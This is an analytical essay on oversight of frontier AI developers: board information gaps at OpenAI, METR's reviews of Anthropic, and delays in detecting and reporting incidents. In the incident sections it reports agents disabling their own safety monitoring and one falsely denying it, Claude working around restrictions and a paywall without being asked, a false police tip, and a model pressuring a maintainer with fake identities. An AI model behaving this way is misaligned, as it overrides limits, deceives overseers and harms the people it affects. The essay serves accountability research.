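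Toner's most serious complaint is that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. In Hagey's account, Altman told directors in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contested changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Altman did not tell the directors Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

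Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, described a similar episode under oath. Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Murati said she did not believe he was telling the truth, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). She had asked the company's top lawyer, whose account differed from Altman's, and made sure the model went through the review.

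Altman has said that he significantly disagrees with Toner's recollection. At the trial he spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Minutes of the joint committee could show how many of the three changes it had approved, but not whether Altman had lied or misremembered.

The directors discovered one discrepancy by comparing accounts with each other, without any company records. In October 2023, after Toner had co-written a paper that seemed to criticise OpenAI, Altman spoke to other directors about removing her. McCauley testified that Altman misled one of them about whether McCauley wanted Toner to go, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The Wall Street Journal reported, more mildly, that Altman had left a misleading impression.

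### An investigation that had to stay secret

The directors had the formal power to close all these gaps. OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware corporation, so any director could have asked for the safety committee's minutes, and a majority could have hired an outside investigator. They used their strongest power, dismissal, but there is no public sign that they first formally demanded records or commissioned an investigation.

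They had a reason to avoid asking for records. Toner says they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he suspected what they were considering, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. A director normally exercises the right to inspect records by asking the company, and if the director suspects the person running it, the request could warn that person. Records sent every month don't give that warning, because nobody has to ask for them.

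The directors relied instead on a few insiders. In October 2023 two executives told them that they could not trust Altman, and sent screenshots. The independent directors also asked Sutskever for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo and sent it to the three of them in a disappearing message.

In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. He had not spoken to several people whose experiences the memo described, including the lawyer in the safety-review episode, because it had not occurred to him. He still did not know whether the model in that episode had gone through the review. He had suggested colleagues for the board to interview but did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. He said the experience had taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge.

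The board had therefore become less dependent on Altman by relying on Murati instead. Her evidence may well have been accurate, since screenshots are original records and she repeated some of her main criticisms under oath. But Sutskever's memo added less independent support than its length suggested, and the directors could not tell what the screenshots left out.

Lack of information was only one reason the board acted late. Sutskever, the director who knew the company best, had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. He waited because, he said, it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. Better access to information for the outside directors would not by itself have changed the votes.

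### What the later board concluded

After the dismissal, more than 95% of employees asked for Altman's return, according to Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair. Toner says staff feared retaliation, had money at stake in a coming share sale, and heard that the company would collapse without Altman. Murati said OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She wanted Altman back despite her complaints, and faulted the board for not following a trustworthy process. Sutskever signed the petition for Altman's return.

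The directors had given the public almost no evidence. Minutes or other company records might have persuaded some employees, though probably not those who mainly wanted to protect their jobs or shares. Secondhand accounts from frightened colleagues were harder to publish than such records.

Taylor and another new director, Larry Summers, then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It found that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, security, finances or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its powers but "without a full inquiry" and without hearing Altman's side, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

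This is compatible with much of what Toner says. A board can lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he tells it about safety procedures, without thinking that any product is dangerous. The summary also says that the old board's public statement accurately recounted its reasons, which confirms what the directors believed but leaves open whether they were right. As Fortune (2024) reported, the summary attributes the events to a breakdown in trust, but it does not identify the statements that caused it or say whether they were true.

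In May 2024 Taylor and Summers wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" over six months, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). They had seen far more evidence than the old board, which counts in Altman's favour. But they had also joined the board as part of the deal that brought him back, and even careful directors cannot tell how much they have not been told.

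The 2026 trial did not settle whether Altman misled the board, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed those claims.

### What OpenAI has changed

In March 2024 OpenAI adopted new governance guidelines, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. A stricter conflicts policy could have brought the startup fund to the board's attention. A hotline could have let Murati's colleagues report concerns without going through her or Altman, provided directors read the messages themselves.

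People must also feel safe raising concerns. In October 2026, safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI said their treatment would make others afraid to do so, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. OpenAI defended the dismissals. Anonymity offers limited protection in a small team, where a manager may guess who knew about a particular training run.

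OpenAI made larger changes in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove those directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could challenge the plan. Both set out conditions, Delaware's in a statement of no objection and California's in a memorandum of understanding.

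Under these conditions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The conditions also protect the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI created in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee now belongs to the Foundation's board. It oversees safety practices in developing and releasing models, and can order changes or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

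Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. When the restructuring took effect, he was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not sit on both. He may attend the company board's meetings and receive the safety information its directors get.

These terms increase the committee's power more than its access to information. If managers send the company's directors only a summary, Kolter's right to the same papers gives him only that summary. Transluce's unredacted findings give the committee one source outside management, but they cover only a six-week project.

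The committee's clearest power is also over releases, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were internal, so halting a release would not have stopped them. The committee's authority over development may let it restrict internal use, and it would help to state this explicitly in the conditions.

### Anthropic's trust and the other boards

Anthropic gives outsiders influence over its board through the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic but hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic must also give the trustees notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

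This design separates the power to choose directors from the job of supervising managers. The trustees still need enough information to judge whether the directors they elect are supervising managers well. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and another senior manager decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate, then shared the decision with the board and the trust. The trustees would therefore have known the decision, but not necessarily which evidence management had rejected.

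The trust's power is also limited. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The company called this a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but it could also discourage trustees from a confrontation they might lose.

Less is public about how safety information reaches the boards of Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and SpaceX. Google's 2025 safety framework names internal councils, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, to review plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities. These councils are management bodies, so their review does not mean that Alphabet's directors have seen the evidence.

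Under a 2020 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, an outside assessor reports on privacy every quarter to a committee of Meta's independent directors. A similar arrangement for AI would give directors a regular source of information other than Mark Zuckerberg and his staff.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that their risk management works, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* explains. Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The White House accord, which is still voluntary, now calls for all three companies to have a board committee that hears from auditors.

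At these companies, a well-informed board may still struggle to act. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control most of them at Alphabet, and Elon Musk has long had voting control of SpaceX. Directors can object, resign or publish their reasons, but a founder with voting control can replace them without a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023.

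### An auditor who works for the board

Internal auditors could provide the routine access that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* proposes that a chief audit executive draw up an audit plan based on the company's main risks, get the board's approval, and report the results to the board. The auditors could examine three layers of the company.

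| Layer | What auditors would check | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Whether tests reveal dangerous abilities and safeguards work | Quickly | High |
| Surrounding systems | Access controls, logs, monitoring and responses to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who may approve a release, and how warnings reach the board | Slowest | Low |

Checking models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce experts and can delay a release. The less demanding checks would have addressed the 2023 complaints better. An auditor who reviewed the joint committee's decisions every quarter could have compared its minutes with what Altman told the board. Because these reviews would have been scheduled, they would not have signalled that anyone suspected him.

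How often to audit is harder to decide. The proposal cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a company releasing at that pace would release about three models between annual audits. Continuous audits would keep up with releases, but they would take time from the engineers who answer auditors' questions. Auditors could review slowly changing matters, such as who may approve a release, once a year and start an immediate review after a serious incident.

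The company must also decide who will do the auditing. In-house auditors know the systems and keep secrets inside the company, but they may hesitate to criticise colleagues who influence their careers. An outside firm is more independent, but it exposes sensitive material to more people. The proposal favours an in-house chief who can bring in outside specialists and give them different levels of access. Secure rooms and time limits could reduce the risk of a leak.

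A reporting line on an organisation chart is not enough to make auditors independent. At WorldCom, the American telecoms company, the internal auditors who uncovered a huge accounting fraud in 2002 answered partly to the chief financial officer who was responsible for it. He asked them to postpone the work, but they took their findings to the board's audit committee, which most auditors would find difficult. An AI developer's board should therefore hire the chief auditor, set their budget, approve any dismissal, and meet them regularly without managers present.

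### What stays inside the boardroom

Outsiders cannot check most of these arrangements. OpenAI has not published WilmerHale's full report, so readers cannot compare its evidence with Toner's account or Altman's. Zilis, who had left the board before the dismissal, testified that her main worry was that the public would not learn what the investigation had found. Such reports usually stay private, partly to protect witnesses, but a fuller summary could have included whether the joint committee approved one change or three.

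In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever halted or altered a release. If it never has, the committee may be timid, or managers may fix problems before it has to intervene. Outsiders cannot tell which is true from the committee's existence and formal powers. The committee could publish how many releases it reviewed each year, how often it required changes, and whether it had seen the raw test results or only management's summary. None of this information would reveal a trade secret or help an attacker.

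## What outsiders learned about AI developers in 2025 and 2026, and when

METR publishes more about its work than OpenAI's safety committee does, usually including what it saw and whether the company removed anything. It has examined Anthropic's models and risk assessments repeatedly since 2025, so its reports show what one evaluator learned at one developer as its access grew.

### Reviews from outside the company

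In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful action by the model itself that helps cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how a small team checked that argument between late August and late October. Anthropic gave the team its unredacted assessment, a critique by its own staff and samples of its test data. It also filled in a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgment depended on, for example that training had not made the model's chain of thought look misleadingly innocent.

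In one answer, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning, so Anthropic revised parts of its assessment. The mistake looks honest, since Anthropic corrected it itself. Anthropic found it because METR knew which answer to question, and a penalty for lying would not have exposed it.

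METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic posted a call for volunteers on its Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time the review was published, METR had interviewed only one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five well-informed employees would have contradicted the company, METR had an 80% chance of hearing no contradiction in one interview, compared with about 4% in fifteen.

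METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Anthropic's tests could miss a bad goal if Opus 4 acted on it without stating it in its reasoning. Anthropic left some technical details out of the public assessment, and METR judged those redactions justified.

METR's next published disagreement was sharper and concerned Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February. The report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Most tests of this ability were too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

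Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, explains that one of the five, whom Anthropic had counted as a no, had never directly answered the question.

The survey could not have supported the conclusion even with a correct count. The most reassuring answer available was "less than 50%". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could truthfully have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people who gave worrying answers, though it saw no reason to think anyone had put strong pressure on them.

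METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because neither its own tests nor months of public use had shown any sign of such an ability. But it thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. The five worrying answers were already public. METR learned of the missing answer and the survey's exact wording only from material that Anthropic sent it privately. Other readers of the February report therefore could not spot either problem for about three months.

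METR had less information when it tested new models. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But it could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to judge more confidently.

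METR got more of that information when it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee who tracks AI's contribution to the company's research. METR could also query the model and see its reasoning for ten business days. Most of the added evidence came from Anthropic's own measurements, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

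*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. The reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced that it would give METR wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. This is weak evidence of openness, because reviewers who see little confidential evidence give the company little to remove.

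### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

While Jurkovic and colleagues worked from one document, other METR staff studied how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. They worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

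METR had wide access to Anthropic's records but not to its unreleased models. Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave METR more than it had expected but could decline any request, and that METR did not ask to try the models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR could not search the company's internal systems freely.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR's main analysis found that Anthropic's score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

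Outsiders normally date a model from its public launch, but internal records showed METR when each model became available to most employees, including models that Anthropic never released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone could have suggested a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, while evidence from the internal models makes a lasting acceleration much more likely.

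But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's published documentation for a Haiku model had already implied a pace of about 1.7. The rise from that to the headline number of 1.9 is small given the uncertainty. The rest of METR's evidence may have mattered more, but the public cannot judge that because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the company down.

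Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is serious for safety as well as commercially, since a faster race would leave every developer less time for safety. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and a reader cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction served. METR had much less trouble with redactions in its earlier pilot at four developers. It said that, apart from exceptions noted in its report on the pilot, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

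Anthropic also used its freedom to narrow the work, dropping a planned check midway through of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no particular reason to think the check was going badly for Anthropic. METR disclosed the change, and also that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of its team, who declined it. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work.

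Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, later asked Anthropic for METR's full, unredacted report. The company declined on December 4, giving the same reason about other developers. Byrne (2026) answered the same day, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that this was a reason not to publish the material, but that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11. Byrne is right that the reason is much weaker when the reader would keep the report confidential, though it still has some force because every extra copy can leak. Anthropic could address that risk by letting committee members read the report in a secure room.

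### What changed besides access

| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could use | Time | What Anthropic did to METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, October 2025 | Unredacted assessment, internal critique, checklist answers, one interview | About ten weeks | Reviewed it, changed nothing |
| Review, May 2026 | Risk report, private supplement, correspondence | About seven weeks from first documents to finished drafts | Could veto it, removed nothing |
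| Model test, June 2026 | Queries to the model, a little extra information | A quick set of 38 tasks | Not stated |
| Model test, September 2026 | Queries with visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview | Ten business days with the model | Could edit the summary |
| Review, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | "Relatively lightweight" | Could veto it, removed nothing |
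| Assessment, November 2026 | Internal research data, about 15 interviews | About 28 person-weeks | Removed most of the key evidence |

METR may have found more cause for concern for reasons other than its greater access. Anthropic's models improved enormously over the same 13 months. In 2025 the company could argue that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, but by late 2026 no one could have said that of its best models. METR also spent more time on the last assessment and asked a different question. An evaluator with only the access METR had in 2025 might also have noticed the acceleration.

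Cases where only the access changed are more informative. METR's follow-up question in 2025 led to a correction of an answer about a model that Anthropic had already released. The correspondence about the survey revealed a missing answer that had been in the company's files all along. The two versions of the August risk report are the best comparison, because the same company wrote both about the same models at the same time.

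### The August report in public and in private

Anthropic released the public version of the report on August 14. It covered February to July and ran to 186 pages. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also disclosed an internal model that appeared more powerful than anything it sold.

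The public version disclosed less about the speed of research than the private version, which alone stated that AI's effect might already exceed a factor of two. Brinsa adds that the private central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

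In Anthropic's defence, 1.97 is less than 2, and those who estimated it believed the true figure was probably lower. But over a year, the gap between 1.97 and 2 amounts to about 11 days of progress at the old pace, far less than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. A reader of the public version would reasonably have assumed the gap was wider.

The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the policy's definition of it as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". On November 5 METR wrote that the models of July 15 had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was commenting on colleagues' findings, thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed.

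Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. The policy allows either basis, so the company could accept the consequences without conceding that the August report had been wrong.

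Both positions are defensible, because the answer depends on whether one counts the whole increase in pace or only AI's share of it. METR's best guess was that the pace had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. On that estimate, Anthropic has reached the threshold if the whole increase counts, but falls short, at 1.8 times the old pace (1 + 0.8), if only AI's share does. The total could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so either method could give either answer.

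It is uncertain whether METR's report prompted Anthropic's statement. The company had reviewed the text before publication. It was also about to sell shares to the public, and a misleading omission can be expensive at such a time. METR did make the difference between the two versions public, 12 weeks after the report came out and 16 weeks after July 15. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, those 16 weeks brought as much progress as 32 weeks used to.

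According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an earlier outside review, for the August report, but had not done so. The trustees may have thought it unnecessary because METR was already at the company.

### When companies noticed incidents, and when they reported them

It is easier to measure how late outsiders learned of an incident than of a research trend, because an incident has an exact date. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

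In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic published a wider set of cases on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny, summarising Axios, describes another case in which Claude got around a paywall to collect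 Georgia's aggregate vote counts for an internal statistics project, although nobody had asked it to. Anthropic said Claude had not touched individual voters' records.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 16, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

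| Event | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the authority concerned heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal | June 2026 | Between June and September | September | By November |
| Claude sends Philadelphia police a false tip | July 2026 | Within about two months | About two months after the tip | By October |
| OpenAI's 19 published cases | Mostly May and June 2026 | By October 16 | Varies by case | By October 16 |
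| OpenAI agents weaken monitoring | Shortly before October 20, 2026 | By October 20 | No outside authority directly affected | October 20 |

Each delay combines the time the developer takes to notice what happened with the time it then takes to tell anyone. Suppose two companies' agents each send the police a false tip on July 10, and both companies tell the police on September 10. The first company discovered the tip on September 8 and spent two days confirming it, while the second discovered it on July 12 and spent two months deciding what to say. The police wait equally long, but the first company needs better monitoring and the second needs a deadline or a penalty.

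The law mostly addresses late reporting. New York's 72-hour limit, for example, starts only when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, so it would not have shortened the two months in which the first company was unaware of its incident. The limit could even give a company a small reason not to look hard for incidents. An overseer could distinguish late detection from late reporting if developers had to record when an incident happened, when an employee or monitor first flagged it, and when they told the people affected.

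Some problems were plainly detected late. A blog post titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in a classifier program that screens for dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons. A right to see records would not have revealed the gap during those months, because Anthropic had not noticed it and nobody had written it down. An evaluator with permission to test the classifier might have found it.

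Weak monitoring also makes late detection more likely in future. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents up to July 21. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected the system in actual use, but METR has not verified this.

In October 2025 METR had already recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, and share them with reviewers, if it wanted arguments based on an absence of incidents to be convincing. The false tip shows the weakness of such arguments. If Anthropic first noticed it in September, the August risk report could not have taken it into account, even though the report covered July.

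The same lag makes the October lists hard to interpret. If developers typically need three months to find an incident, a list compiled in mid-October would contain many cases from May and June and few from August and September, even if the agents had misbehaved equally often throughout. An outsider could wrongly conclude from the list that agents had improved over the summer.

The totals are also a poor way to compare companies. If two developers each have 100 incidents, and one finds and publishes 19 while the other finds and publishes five, the more careful developer will look almost four times as dangerous. Overseers would need to know how many tasks each developer's agents performed and how often its monitors catch incidents that testers plant.

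Outside testers can cause incidents too. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real volunteer software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. An evaluator that demands prompt reporting from developers should be ready to publish the dates of its own incidents.

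### Employees as a source

Several of these facts reached outsiders because employees talked to evaluators with their employer's permission. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who it thought lacked such permission. According to CBS News, it accused them of breaching its trust by sharing information with METR, and they warned that colleagues would now be afraid to speak up.

Both could be right. A company must be able to dismiss people who give away its secrets, and METR also works with OpenAI's competitors. Even a researcher with good motives may not know that a harmless-looking file would be valuable to a rival.

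But OpenAI itself had invited METR, which is neither a competitor nor a newspaper, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and later chose it for the November pilot. Whether the dismissals were fair therefore depends largely on what the three researchers shared. If they shared a record of model behaviour that METR could properly have requested, the damage to OpenAI was probably slight and dismissal looks severe. OpenAI's case is much stronger if they shared methods that would help a rival, whatever they intended.

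The dismissals could deter other employees from speaking up, whoever was right. Suppose ten engineers know about a serious fault, and each has a 20% chance of telling an evaluator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 89%. If the dismissals cut each engineer's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one speaks up falls to 40%. The engineers will also influence one another, so the real drop could be larger.

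Employees' fear of speaking up also makes a lack of complaints harder to interpret. During the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about its risk report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports that it was breaking its safety policy on sabotage. That is reassuring if employees feel free to speak, but a company whose employees did not feel free would give the same answer. Private interviews help if the evaluator chooses some of the interviewees and the employer does not learn what each one said.

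Employees are also more reliable about some things than others. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls at Anthropic, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and itself estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast. The two figures measure different things, since an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run. An engineer's account of what happened on a particular day, or of which log recorded it, is easier to check than such an estimate and is usually better evidence.

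Developers could reduce the conflict by publishing a list of subjects that any employee may discuss with an embedded evaluator without asking first. The list could include incidents, failed safety tests and changes to monitoring, but exclude training methods and customers' data. An engineer who repaired a grader would then know that they could describe the fault but not hand over the training code.
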